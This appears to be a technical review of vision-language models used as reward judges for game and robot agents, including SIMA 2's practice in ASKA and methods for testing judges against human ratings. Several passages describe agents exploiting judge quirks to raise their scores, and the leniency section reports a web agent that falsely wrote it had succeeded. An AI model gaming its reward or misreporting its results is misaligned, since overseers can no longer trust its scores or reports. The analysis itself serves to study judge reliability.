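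Some tasks also can't be scored consistently one position at a time. In a small test called RingWorld, the agent has to keep moving clockwise round a loop. Each position should score higher than the one before it, but a full lap returns the agent to the start, which can't score higher than itself. An agent trained on scores for single positions failed this task.

*VLM-AR3L* therefore trains a second network on the same labels. This network takes two frames and estimates the probability that one is better than the other. During play, it compares the current frame with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders. The relative reward is +1 if it gives the current frame more than a 52% chance of being better and, with the order reversed, gives the earlier frame less than 48%. It is −1 if the results point the other way and 0 if they are inconsistent or too close. The total reward is

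R = 0.5 × (score of the current frame) + 0.5 × (relative reward)

with both parts on the same scale. An agent that stands and looks at a cow earns no relative reward, because the current frame is no better than the earlier one. It can still collect the score for the current frame, so the combination reduces the incentive to stand still without removing it.

The table gives success rates for the four Minecraft tasks. VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both used labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

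| Source of reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-AR3L | 85% | 95% | 70% | 52% |
| RL-VLM-F (scores for single frames) | 53% | 50% | 47% | 29% |
| CLIP | 59% | 37% | 40% | 2% |
| MineCLIP | 11% | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Hand-written, with partial credit | 99% | 38% | 67% | 58% |
| Success only | 84% | 37% | 47% | 15% |

The relative reward seems to help on all four tasks. The exact figures are less certain, because Chen and colleagues trained three agents per method and reported the best checkpoint of each. They also describe running five test episodes per checkpoint, which can only give success rates in multiples of 20%, yet they report 95% for milking with no variation between the three agents. They must have calculated some of the rates in another way. The hand-written reward for milking, given for approaching the cow and for collecting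 the milk, seems to have been badly tuned, since agents trained with it had a success rate of 38%.

The researchers measured success on each of these tasks with the game's own checks, so none of the tasks is fuzzy. The agent also started with the right tool and an animal nearby, so the experiment doesn't test whether frame comparisons can guide an agent through a long walk to a good waterfall site.

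The accuracy of the labels depended heavily on the VLM and the prompt. To measure it, Chen and colleagues built 100 image pairs with known answers for each task, half of which showed an improvement. With a one-line prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 76% to 82% of the Minecraft pairs. When the prompt asked it to describe both images before answering, its accuracy on the spider task fell from 82% to 62%. Phi-3.5, a small open model, improved from 58% to 90% on the milking task when the prompt asked only whether the second image was better. It therefore seems worth testing several prompts on labelled pairs before training, rather than assuming that more reasoning helps.

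More accurate labels didn't always produce a better agent, though. Phi-3.5 was right more often than Gemini on milking and shearing, at 90% on both, but agents trained on its labels succeeded less often (81% and 53%) than those trained on Gemini's. The results varied a lot between runs, so this may be chance. Phi-3.5's mistakes may also have been more consistent, or fallen on pairs that mattered more.

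### Ranking pictures of the goal

The evidence for several other methods comes mostly from simulated robot tasks. Progress in these tasks is easier to judge than in most games because the camera stays still and only one object needs to be tracked. With enough labels, the robot tasks may not show which method is better. VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both succeeded every time on the six tasks outside Minecraft that Chen and colleagues tried.

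The methods do differ when labels are scarce. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) used a VLM to look for a picture of the finished task among the agent's own images. If the VLM prefers a new image to the current favourite, the image joins a list of up to ten candidates. The VLM keeps comparing the candidates, and each result adjusts their Elo ratings. A single wrong answer moves a rating only a little, and later comparisons can correct it.

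The agent's reward is minus the distance between the current image and the top-rated one. To measure that distance, a separate network compresses each image into 16 numbers. It learns to do this without labels, from all the images the agent has seen. The VLM therefore only has to identify the goal, not score the images leading up to it.

On the robot-arm tasks, GoalLadder needed about 4,500 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash on average. Over all seven tasks, including two simpler ones, its agents succeeded about 95% of the time. RL-VLM-F reached about 45% with the same VLM and rate of feedback. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues where RL-VLM-F achieved perfect results, it received labels more often, the camera was centred on the object, and the gripper started close to the object.

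GoalLadder would be a poor fit for the waterfall task. Once a waterfall picture reached the top of the list, the agent would get more reward for copying its colours and shapes than for finding an equally good view that looked different. Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity may be a poor measure of progress in some settings, and that their method assumes one image is enough to judge by.

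### Ratings instead of comparisons

Comparing clips wastes some of the VLM's queries. If both clips show a robot arm waving beside a closed drawer, the VLM may output a preference with no basis, or it may output no preference, in which case RL-VLM-F discards the pair. Rating each clip "bad" would at least train the reward model to score both as bad. Rating also takes only one clip per query, which roughly halves the input.

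Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, developed a method of this kind called ERL-VLM. Gemini 1.5 Pro looks at one image or a short sequence, analyses it, and picks a class such as "bad", "average" or "good". The reward model predicts a total reward for the clip, rescaled to a number R between 0 and 1. The probability of each class is proportional to

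exp(−(R − lower boundary) × (R − upper boundary))

The exponent is positive only if R lies between the class's two boundaries. With two classes divided at 0.5 and an R of 0.8, the exponent is 0.06 for "good" and −0.24 for "bad", which gives "good" a probability of 57%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the ratings.

The boundaries between classes are hard to set early in training, when nearly every clip is bad. The algorithm sets them so that the share of clips in each class matches the ratings in the current batch, so it can't work out where to separate the classes if the batch contains only "bad" clips. Luu and colleagues therefore included every class in each batch and gave more weight to the rare classes.

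They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error to limit the damage from wrong ratings. Under cross-entropy, a label to which the reward model gives a 1% chance pulls on that probability 50 times as hard as one to which it gives 50%. This helps if the label is right but does harm if the VLM has made a mistake. Under mean absolute error, which adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label, every label pulls equally hard. This change helped more than the balanced batches did.

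The researchers tested the method on three robot-arm tasks, with 10,000 ratings for each, and on 20 tasks in a simulated kitchen, with 1,500 ratings in total. The kitchen is more like a game, since the agent moves around and follows written instructions, such as putting an object in a certain place. With 75 answers per kitchen task, RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing, while ERL-VLM learned useful behaviour. ERL-VLM did best in six of seven comparisons, which covered the three robot-arm tasks and four groups of kitchen tasks.

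Wang and colleagues found that comparisons work better than scores, but they had asked for a number between 0 and 1, whereas in ERL-VLM the VLM chooses one of a few classes. Luu and colleagues found that two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole and three for opening a drawer, while four were worse on both. Like human raters, VLMs seem to have trouble using a fine scale consistently.

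Developers can also ask a VLM to score a whole video against written criteria, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini for SIMA 2. ERL-VLM is better evidence of how well VLMs rate short clips with a visible outcome than of how well they rate ten minutes of building.

### Training the policy without a reward model

In all these methods, the agent learns from a stand-in for the VLM, such as a reward model or a target image, and any errors in the stand-in affect the policy. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removes the stand-in. Its method, PLARE, has Gemini compare pairs of short segments from recorded trajectories, then trains the policy to make the actions in the preferred segment more likely than those in the other.

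The calculation resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, with the policy's own probabilities in place of rewards. For each segment, let

S = α × Σ γ^t ln π(action at t | situation at t)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, α is a constant and γ gives slightly less weight to later actions. The predicted chance that A is the better segment is

P = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(λ S_B))

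where λ adjusts the weight of the rejected segment. Suppose each segment contains a single action, α and λ are both 1, and the policy gives A's action a probability of 40% and B's 20%. P is then 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If Gemini preferred A, training increases the 40% and reduces the 20%.

Gemini received the first, middle and last frame of each segment. More frames would have shown the movement better, but they made each query much slower. Collecting 10,000 comparisons took about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds each. A contractor took about as long to compare two short Atari clips, so for clips like these the VLM saves wages rather than time per answer, though it can also run overnight.

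The test used four simulated robot-arm tasks with 2,500 recorded episodes, about half of them successful.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Cloning the recordings | 52% |
| RL-VLM-F | 62% |
| PLARE | 70% |
| Same training as PLARE, with correct labels | 78% |

Between 19% and 31% of Gemini's labels were wrong, depending on the task, but they still produced about two thirds of the improvement over cloning that correct labels did. Leaving out the pairs that Gemini labeled equal helped on all four tasks. On the plate-sliding task, 36% of the queries were wasted on such pairs. RL-VLM-F may have been at a disadvantage, because it was designed for agents that keep playing during training.

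PLARE also trained faster, in 0.4 hours instead of 1.3. But it doesn't produce a reward model, which the developer could have used to score new play or train a second agent. The policy can learn which recorded actions were better, but if nobody in the recordings found a scenic hill, the comparisons can't teach it how to get to one. Luu and colleagues suggest longer tasks with several stages as future work.

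### Annotating recorded races

Researchers can also use recordings to train an agent that takes instructions about its style while it plays. Schmid and Frosio (2026) tried this with the racing game Trackmania in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*. They recorded 25,000 frames of a person driving on a short track (only about 21 minutes at 20 frames per second), along with the keys pressed.

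For every sixth frame, they asked the VLM Qwen-3.5 for the probability that the car was in the middle of the road, that it was moving forward, and that it was hitting a barrier. This comes to about 12,500 answers. They filled in the frames between by interpolation, then added up each reward over the following 1.5 seconds:

return at time t = Σ 0.99^k × (reward at t + k), for k from 0 to 30 frames

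The agent learned to predict the person's next key presses from the last six frames, the last keys pressed and these three returns. During training, the returns describe what the person went on to do, but during play the developer sets them to describe what the agent should do. Setting the first return high should make the agent drive the way the person did when the car stayed in the middle.

To check the result, the researchers used a plugin that reads the car's position from the game. They averaged 100 runs for each setting.

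| Instruction to the agent | Time in the middle of the road | Time hitting a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the middle | 37% | 11% |
| Stay in the middle | 43% | 9% |
| None (ordinary cloning) | 45% | 5% |

Schmid and Frosio emphasise that the agent's behaviour changed with the instruction, from 37% to 43%, but this is a small change, and the agent with no instruction stayed in the middle even more and hit the barriers less. The instructions had some effect on style, but the agent that could follow them drove worse than a simple clone. The instructions' effect was clear in the first bend and tended to disappear later on the track. The researchers think that small errors carried the car into situations missing from the recordings, where the agent could no longer follow the instruction.

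The agent also learned to predict the rewards, which would make it a cheap annotator if the predictions were good. It predicted forward movement accurately but barrier collisions poorly. When told to stay in the middle, it detected only 8% of the moments when the car was hitting a barrier. Its overall accuracy on that question was 91%, no better than always answering "no", because the car was hitting a barrier only 9% of the time.

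Several things may have gone wrong. Collisions are rare, so the training data contained few of them. A collision can last only a few frames, and Qwen-3.5 gave one answer for every six frames. The agent also saw the game at a much lower resolution than Qwen-3.5 did, which may have hidden collision sparks. The researchers compared the agent's predictions with the game data but did not report how accurate Qwen-3.5's answers were, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Checking a few hundred of those answers would show whether to change the questions or the agent.

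Schmid and Frosio suggest letting a partly trained agent drive and having the VLM annotate the new recordings. This would supply examples of situations where the agent goes wrong, without a person having to drive or label anything. Collisions would still be rare, so the developer might still have to stage some.

### Choosing a form of feedback

The best choice depends mainly on how much of the play the judge has to see. The suggestions in the table are a starting point for a pilot. Those tested only on robots are less certain to work for games. None of the experiments above included a task as loosely defined as the scenic waterfall.

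| Kind of task | Feedback to try first | Tested on | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a recognisable scene, such as an ocean | Similarity between frames and a description | Minecraft | Rewards looking at the right thing without doing anything |
| Make progress in a game that prints messages | Comparisons of messages | NetHack | Ignores the situation behind the message |
| Do something short with visible steps, such as milking a cow | Comparisons of frames, rewarding both the current state and progress | Minecraft, simulated robots | Misses small details, such as a full bucket |
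| Reach one fixed arrangement of objects | Ranked pictures of the goal | Simulated robots | Penalises good results that look different |
| Reach a result with two or three clear levels | Ratings in two or three classes | Simulated robots and kitchen | Learns little while nearly all play is bad |
| Improve on recorded play without playing more | Comparisons that train the policy directly | Simulated and real robots | Can't teach behaviour missing from the recordings |
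| Adjust a driving or playing style on request | Questions about recorded play | Trackmania | Misses rare or very brief events |
| Produce something people judge by its looks, such as a scenic picture | Comparisons of the finished results | Not tested in these experiments | Ignores damage done along the way |

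## A worked case: SIMA 2 trained on Gemini's scores

Most of the experiments with VLM judges taught an agent one skill at a time, such as milking a cow or opening a drawer. Google DeepMind tried something broader with SIMA 2, its agent that follows instructions in many 3D games. After the usual training, the agent practised in a game it had never played, with Gemini choosing the tasks and scoring the attempts.

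### The agent before it practised alone

SIMA 2 is itself a Gemini model, built from the small, fast Flash-Lite version. It receives an instruction and the picture on the screen, but no hidden information from the game. It writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

According to *SIMA 2*, most of the agent's training data is recordings of people playing. Some players described their play afterwards. In other sessions, one person gave instructions while another played, so the instruction always came before the action. Gemini added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings. The agent then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

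Gemini models without this training were very poor players. On the programmatic tests, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%. A poor player can still be a useful judge, but these figures don't measure how often Gemini recognises success correctly.

The researchers kept several games out of this training, including Minecraft and ASKA, and chose ASKA for the main practice experiments. ASKA is a Viking survival game where the player builds a village and assigns jobs to the villagers. It went on sale only in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained little of it either. SIMA 2 could already do a few things there, such as finding a campfire, and on programmatic tests it beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than ten percentage points.

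### One round of practice

Suppose the agent is standing near a burning campfire in ASKA. A round of practice goes like this:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, proposes something the agent can probably do from there, such as "Extinguish the campfire".
2. The agent tries, and the system records a video.
3. A separate Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
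4. The system stores the attempt with its score.
5. The agent trains on the stored attempts, and the new version starts the next round.

The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so without unnecessary actions. An agent that puts out the fire at once should therefore score higher than one that first runs round the village. Rewarding directness is reasonable for a companion that takes orders, though it could discourage an agent from looking around when it needs to.

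The researchers can steer what the agent practises by changing the task setter's prompt. They can also give the task setter the agent's latest scores, so that it sets more tasks of the kind the agent does badly. For example, the agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike the menus in the training games, until the task setter gave it crafting tasks.

The researchers say that the agent trains on its scored experience but don't name the algorithm for this stage. The choice of algorithm affects how much differences between the judge's scores matter. If the agent copies every attempt that scored at least 50, a 55 and a 95 have the same effect. If it tries to maximise the score, it will learn whatever turns a 55 into a 95, including ways to exploit any quirks of the judge.

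### Where people still took part

DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* describes the agent as improving on failed tasks "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This fairly describes the practice rounds in the full version, where nobody demonstrated a task or scored an attempt, but people did a good deal of work before and after those rounds.

| Stage | People | Gemini |
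|---|---|---|
| First training | Played the games and described their play | Added reasoning, dialogue and further descriptions |
| Setting practice tasks | Supplied a fixed set of tasks for one experiment | Set the tasks in the full version |
| Scoring practice | Compared recordings, which the researchers used to calibrate the rubric | Scored every attempt |
| Testing the agent before it practised alone | Rated videos from six training games, five people per video | – |
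| Testing the agent afterwards | Gave instructions in a new game of ASKA | Scored the fixed tasks and the tasks in generated worlds |

Human judgement entered the scoring only during calibration. The researchers adjusted the rubric until Gemini's scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of recordings from a small set. This takes far less human time than labelling every attempt, since a developer can reuse the rubric for as many attempts as they have the computing power to score.

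Preferences can't show where the line between success and failure should be, though. If a person prefers recording A to recording B, scores of 80 and 60 agree with that preference, but so do scores of 40 and 30. With a threshold of 50, both recordings count as successes under the first pair of scores and as failures under the second. To place the threshold, the researchers would need people's verdicts on single recordings. They collected such verdicts and mention calibrating reward models as one purpose of their human ratings, but their account of the rubric refers only to preference pairs.

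It is also unclear which games the calibration recordings came from. If they came from the training games, they did not test whether Gemini could judge ASKA. Some practice tasks involved objects specific to ASKA, such as a rain collector. If Gemini mistook another barrel for the rain collector, the agent would learn to walk to the wrong barrel and its score would still go up.

### The fixed set of ASKA tasks

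The first experiment left out the task setter, so the agent faced the same tasks in every round. These tasks included gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter, walking to the raw food silo and opening the menu of the workshop hut. For comparison, the researchers recorded people with at least several hours of experience playing ASKA, and Gemini scored those recordings too.

At first the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them and averaged higher than the experienced players. It learned to find objects it had not recognised before and to put out a campfire.

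If the scores are right, SIMA 2 improved a lot in a new game without any new demonstrations. But Gemini supplied both these scores and the training signal, so part of the rise may come from play that Gemini overrates, as can happen with any reward model. The rise alone doesn't show that people would agree with the scores.

Beating the experienced players is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rubric rewards directness. Suppose a player completes a task ten times out of ten but looks around on the way, and scores 75 each time. An agent that goes straight to the goal in eight attempts, scoring 95, and fails the other two with a score of 10 has an average of

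(8 × 95 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 78

The agent gets a higher average score than the players even though it fails a fifth of the time. If people judged whether each attempt by the agent and the players succeeded, the success rates would show how reliable each is, separately from how tidily each plays.

If a task's score is an average over several attempts, as seems likely, the agent can also score above the threshold of 50 on a task it often fails. Six attempts at 90 and four at 10 would average 58, although the agent failed 40% of the time.

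The SIMA 2 report and its appendices give neither the judge's error rate, which is the most important missing figure, nor the number of calibration pairs. The judge's errors matter most early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose the judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge passes 18 successes and 8 failures, so 31% of the attempts it passes are actually failures. Once the agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the judge passes 72 successes and 2 failures, and that share falls to about 3%.

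So a judge with scattered errors could still help the agent start learning, and the training data would become cleaner as the agent improved. But if the judge always made the same mistake, such as rewarding the agent for walking to the wrong barrel, the agent would walk there more often, and a larger share of the passes on that task would be wrong.

The researchers could have checked for this without hiring anyone, by running their existing programmatic tests for ASKA on the agent after its practice. They had already used these tests to compare SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 before any practice in the game. They had also given 25 of the tasks to people who had never played ASKA, who succeeded 32% of the time on their first attempts. Testing the agent again after practice would have measured its progress independently of Gemini's scores, but the researchers report no such result. The tests would miss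 some tasks, since they rely mainly on text and colours on the screen, but a clear improvement on them would be hard to attribute to lenient scoring.

### Progress through the technology tree

In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. The researchers told it to concentrate on skills needed to progress in ASKA, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. They then tested the agent in a new game, where a person told it what to do, and recorded how far it got along the technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings that a player unlocks. The shortest route they chart ends with summoning the first villager.

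After the extra practice, the agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the version of SIMA 2 that hadn't had it, and built a shelter within the one-hour limit. This is the best evidence that the practice made it better at the game. A player can build a shelter only after gathering the materials and using the right menus, regardless of how Gemini scores the attempt. If Gemini's scores had been mostly wrong, practice guided by them probably wouldn't have helped the agent get so far.

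In this test, the person giving instructions can improve an agent's results by breaking a job into easy steps or rephrasing a request when the agent gets stuck. Such help would benefit all three agents, so it explains the gap between them only if the last one got better help. An instructor who knows which agent is playing might give it better help unintentionally. A fixed script of instructions, or an instructor who didn't know which agent was playing, would prevent this. The researchers mention neither safeguard and don't report how many games each agent played. Luck affects results in ASKA, for instance through how far away the nearest wood and stone are, so one good hour would be weaker evidence than five.

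The result also covers only part of what Gemini had to score. Crafting and building are relatively easy to judge because they leave visible changes in the game. Reaching a shelter doesn't show whether Gemini was right about the barrel, or whether its scores for directness match what players find annoying. None of the tasks the researchers list depends much on taste, whereas the BASALT raters also had to decide whether a house suited its village.

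### Practice in generated worlds

The researchers also ran the loop in worlds made by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates a 3D scene from a description or a picture and updates it as the agent moves. They used urban worlds for practice and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved finding something. In one practice task the agent looked for a lollipop in a sweet shop, and in one test it had to reach a red mushroom.

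Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, although the agent had never practised in a natural world. The researchers call this a preliminary example, but it is useful evidence that the agent had not simply memorised the streets and shops it practised in.

The higher scores in the test worlds are weaker evidence that the agent had become better at finding things, because Gemini scored those worlds too. If Gemini gave too much credit for stopping in front of any red object, an agent could learn that habit in a training world, such as a sweet shop, and earn points for it in a test world, such as a forest. A 25-point gain is also ambiguous. A rise from 30 to 55 means the agent went from failing to succeeding, while a rise from 60 to 85 may mean only that it took a shorter route to something it could already find.

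Whether an agent has found a large, distinctive object is probably among the easier things to judge from video, so I expect fewer errors here than on ASKA's menus. But developers have fewer ways to catch the judge's errors. A conventional game records what the player is carrying, even if outside programs can't always read that record, whereas Genie 3 generates what the agent sees and has no inventory or server log. People would have to check a sample of the videos. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with sound and more advanced physics, which could make the practice more varied, but people would still need to check the videos.

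### Longer games

The researchers acknowledge that SIMA 2 has a short memory and still has trouble with long tasks in which it must keep checking whether it has reached its goal. DeepMind's next games project directly addresses this weakness. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) announce a research programme in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players trade, form alliances and fight over territory in one shared universe. The work starts in an offline copy of the game, away from real players. Moufarek and Bolton still present SIMA 2 as the company's general game agent and give no new results on self-improvement.

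Moufarek and Bolton want agents that can plan over weeks, months or even years. SIMA 2's judge scored one video per attempt, which is practical for a short task such as putting out a campfire. A month of trading in EVE would produce 720 hours of video if the agent played continuously, and a sensible purchase in the first week might look like a waste of money until the fourth. A judge would need summaries or the game's records of trades and losses, and so would a person checking its scores.

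## Testing an AI judge against human ratings

Google DeepMind's report on SIMA 2 doesn't give Gemini's error rate as a judge, but other developers can measure their own judge's error rate fairly cheaply. If three people each rate 300 recordings at three minutes per recording, the work takes 45 hours and costs $675 at $15 an hour. It is harder to choose recordings that make a fair test and to work out from the results how much of the agent's reward will be wrong.

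### Collecting the ratings

The test has four steps:

1. Draw recordings at random from the current policy's play.
2. Have at least three people rate each recording separately, without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Measure how often the people agree with one another.
4. Run the judge on the same recordings and compare its verdicts with the majority's.

The recordings should come from the current policy because some agents' failures are easier to recognise than others'. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested AI models as judges of about 1,300 attempts at tasks on websites and desktop computers. They warn that weak agents can make a judge look better than it is, because an attempt that goes round in circles is easy to mark as a failure. In the waterfall task, a judge that correctly fails an agent for staring at the ground may still pass a later agent that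 takes its picture just before the water starts to fall. Developers should also keep the test recordings separate from any they used to write the judge's prompt, since the prompt may fit those unusually well.

How often raters agree with each other matters because they make mistakes too. Suppose raters choose the better of two recordings, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. A judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with a single rater on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A developer who saw only the 74% might reject a judge that is better than the raters. Comparing the judge with the majority vote of three raters raises the figure to 82%.

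People disagree even about tasks with definite goals. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students judged 931 recordings of AI agents using Android phones and labeled each a success or a failure. Two students gave the same label 88.4% of the time. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found 89.3% agreement between experts on a set of web tasks. In both studies, the raters then discussed the disputed cases and settled on one label. Discussion probably improves the labels, but the developer should keep the original votes, because only those show how hard the recordings were to judge.

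### Why overall agreement misleads

If people and the judge mark each attempt as a success or a failure, overall agreement is the share of attempts on which they give the same verdict. Three other figures separate the kinds of error:

- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes.
- Recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes.
- Failure detection, or specificity, is the share of real failures that the judge fails.

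A failure that the judge passes is a false positive. It does particular harm in training, because it rewards the agent for failing.

Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. If s is the agent's success rate, r the judge's recall and d its failure detection, then

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − d))

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts and a judge that is right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures.

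| Agent's success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Share of passes that are wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 84% | 0.24 |

Overall agreement is 90% in every row. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, drops as the success rate drops, so it gives some warning, but it doesn't measure how much of the reward is wrong. In the last row, a useless judge that marked every attempt as a failure would agree with people 98% of the time.

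To keep false positives to a tenth of its passes, this judge could wrongly pass only one failure in 90 if the agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, and one in 490 if it succeeds in 2%. This is another reason to start from a cloned agent that sometimes succeeds. Because precision depends on the success rate, which was 53% in the phone recordings, a developer can't copy a precision figure from a published test. They should instead take recall and failure detection from the test and put their own agent's success rate into the formula, though recall and failure detection may also change as the agent's play changes.

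Low success rates also make the judge difficult to test. At a 2% success rate, a random sample of 300 recordings contains about six successes, too few to measure recall. It is more efficient to run the judge first, then have people rate perhaps 100 recordings that it passed and 200 that it failed, without telling them which are which. The passed recordings give a direct estimate of precision, but the failed ones are less informative about recall. In the last row of the table, the judge missed two successes among the 884 attempts it failed, so a sample of 200 would probably contain none. It could also contain none if the judge had missed 13, which would lower its recall from 90% to 58%.

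The best measure of a judge depends on its use. Wang and colleagues compared 30 combinations of judging method and model on the phone recordings. Those with a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranked agents more like people did, while precision alone was unrelated to ranking quality. Precision may matter more for training. The researchers trained agents with two judges that were both 88.8% accurate. The agent whose judge had 94% precision succeeded on 42.6% of the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the agent whose judge had 80% precision. An agent trained on programmatic checks reached 54.6%. The comparison between the two judges is weak evidence, because these were each agent's best results during training, and the two agents were level on the full set of tasks when training ended.

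### Tests on gameplay

In *PlaySuite*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) had AI models play 5,734 small independent games and needed one measure of progress for all of them. Their judge, a small open model called Qwen3.5-9B, receives one video frame per second and lists events such as a rise in the score or the start of a new level. A fixed rule then converts the list into a rating on a five-step scale, from no progress to finishing the game. Six people rated 60 of the videos. The judge's rating was within one step of a person's 90.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% between two people.

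Being within one level is an easy test on this scale, because the models made real progress in only a minority of games and a judge that always answered "minimal" would be within one level of "none", "minimal" and "partial". The researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters. It was 0.624 for the six people and 0.605 with the judge added as a seventh. The drop is small partly because the judge is in only 6 of the 21 pairs of raters. If the correction for chance stayed about the same, alpha for those six pairs was roughly 0.56.

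*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4o to judge recordings of Minecraft play. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each task, then scored frames from a recording on six qualities, such as progress, efficiency and creativity. Twenty expert players compared pairs of recordings. On task progress, GPT-4o's choices had an average F1 score of 84 out of 100 against the players' choices, while MineCLIP, an older model that matches video clips to text, scored 35. GPT-4o scored 100 on survival and exploration but 62 on crafting, where small details decide the result.

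Before calculating these scores, the researchers removed every pair that the players had called a tie or "both bad", which left 236 pairs and made the test much easier. In BASALT, crowdworkers called 37% of pairs a draw, and a judge that supplies rewards has to deal with such pairs too. GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 for creativity on the remaining pairs. When it rated recordings one at a time, though, its creativity ratings correlated with the players' at only 0.63. The players' ratings correlated with one another at 0.69, so much of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste. For task progress, the correlation was 0.78 between GPT-4o and the players and 0.83 among the players.

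A video judge seems to be less reliable than code for checking definite events. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 100 games built by AI coding agents. People labelled 1,200 statements about how the games should work, such as "spikes hurt the player", as true or false. The video judge accepted 81% of the true statements and rejected 75% of the false ones. Code that ran the games and read their state accepted 91% of the true statements and rejected 94% of the false ones. If only one statement in ten were true, 73% of the statements the video judge accepted would be false, compared with 36% for the code. A vision-language model did better at judging appearance, where its scores for 200 clips had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's scores.

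### Tests on web, phone and software agents

Most other tests concern agents that don't play games. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent on a vision-language model's scores of 1 for failure, 3 for partial success and 5 for success. Three people scored a sample of attempts on the same scale. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) had people submit web tasks and vote for the better of two agents or a tie, then asked two models to choose. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long software projects, including browser games such as five-in-a-row. Four experts and the AI judges scored the results with the same detailed rubrics.

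| Test | What the judge had to do | Sample | Judge compared with people | People compared with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Score web attempts on three levels | 100 attempts | 88.3% exact agreement | Not reported |
| Anupam and colleagues | Pick the better web agent, or a tie | 25 pairs | 68% agreement for GPT-4o, 58% for o4-mini | 63.2% for a majority of new raters against the original votes |
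| Lù and colleagues | Pass or fail web attempts | 1,302 attempts | Precision of 70% at best | 89.3% agreement |
| Wang and colleagues | Pass or fail phone attempts | 931 attempts | 76% to 91% agreement | 88.4% agreement |
| Li and colleagues | Score software projects from 0 to 10 | 50 tasks | Kappa of 0.93 | Not reported |

The figures differ partly because the tasks differ. A rubric for a software project can list separate requirements, such as a board that responds to clicks, and each is fairly easy to check, which probably explains much of the 0.93 figure. In a vote between two web agents or two waterfall pictures, each voter decides what makes one better.

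Anupam and colleagues conclude that a sizable gap separates the models from people. Their figures don't clearly support this for GPT-4o, which matched the original votes at least as often as a majority of new human raters did. Most of the human disagreement was about when to call a tie. Once the researchers removed ties, the new majority matched the original vote every time. With only 25 pairs, the 68% figure is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

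The 88.3% is hard to interpret without precision, recall or the share of attempts that failed. It also can't be an exact share of 100 attempts, so the true count is unclear. Wu and colleagues also report that 96.7% of the judge's scores were within one level of the human scores, but on a three-level scale a judge that always answered "partial success" would reach 100%.

Several of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better. A high score on web pages would still be weak evidence that a model can judge Minecraft, because a web page usually shows in text what has happened, while a judge of a Minecraft recording may have to infer it from a few blocks in the distance.

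### Leniency towards the agent

AI judges often pass failed attempts, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. They tested 14 models and settings, which passed 80% to 96% of successful attempts but caught only 34% to 78% of failures. GPT-5 caught the most failures, but if an agent succeeded 10% of the time, about 70% of GPT-5's passes would still be wrong. The reference labels came from scripts that the researchers had corrected, so some apparent errors may only be disagreements with a script.

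Lù and colleagues describe how such mistakes happen. In one case, a user told an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. If a game agent writes out its reasoning, as SIMA 2 can, the developer should test the judge with and without that text.

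In tests by Andrade and colleagues, asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped. A single verdict on failed website attempts was wrong about half the time, so the majority was often wrong too. Offering "partial success" as a third option raised failure detection on these tasks from 36% to 47%.

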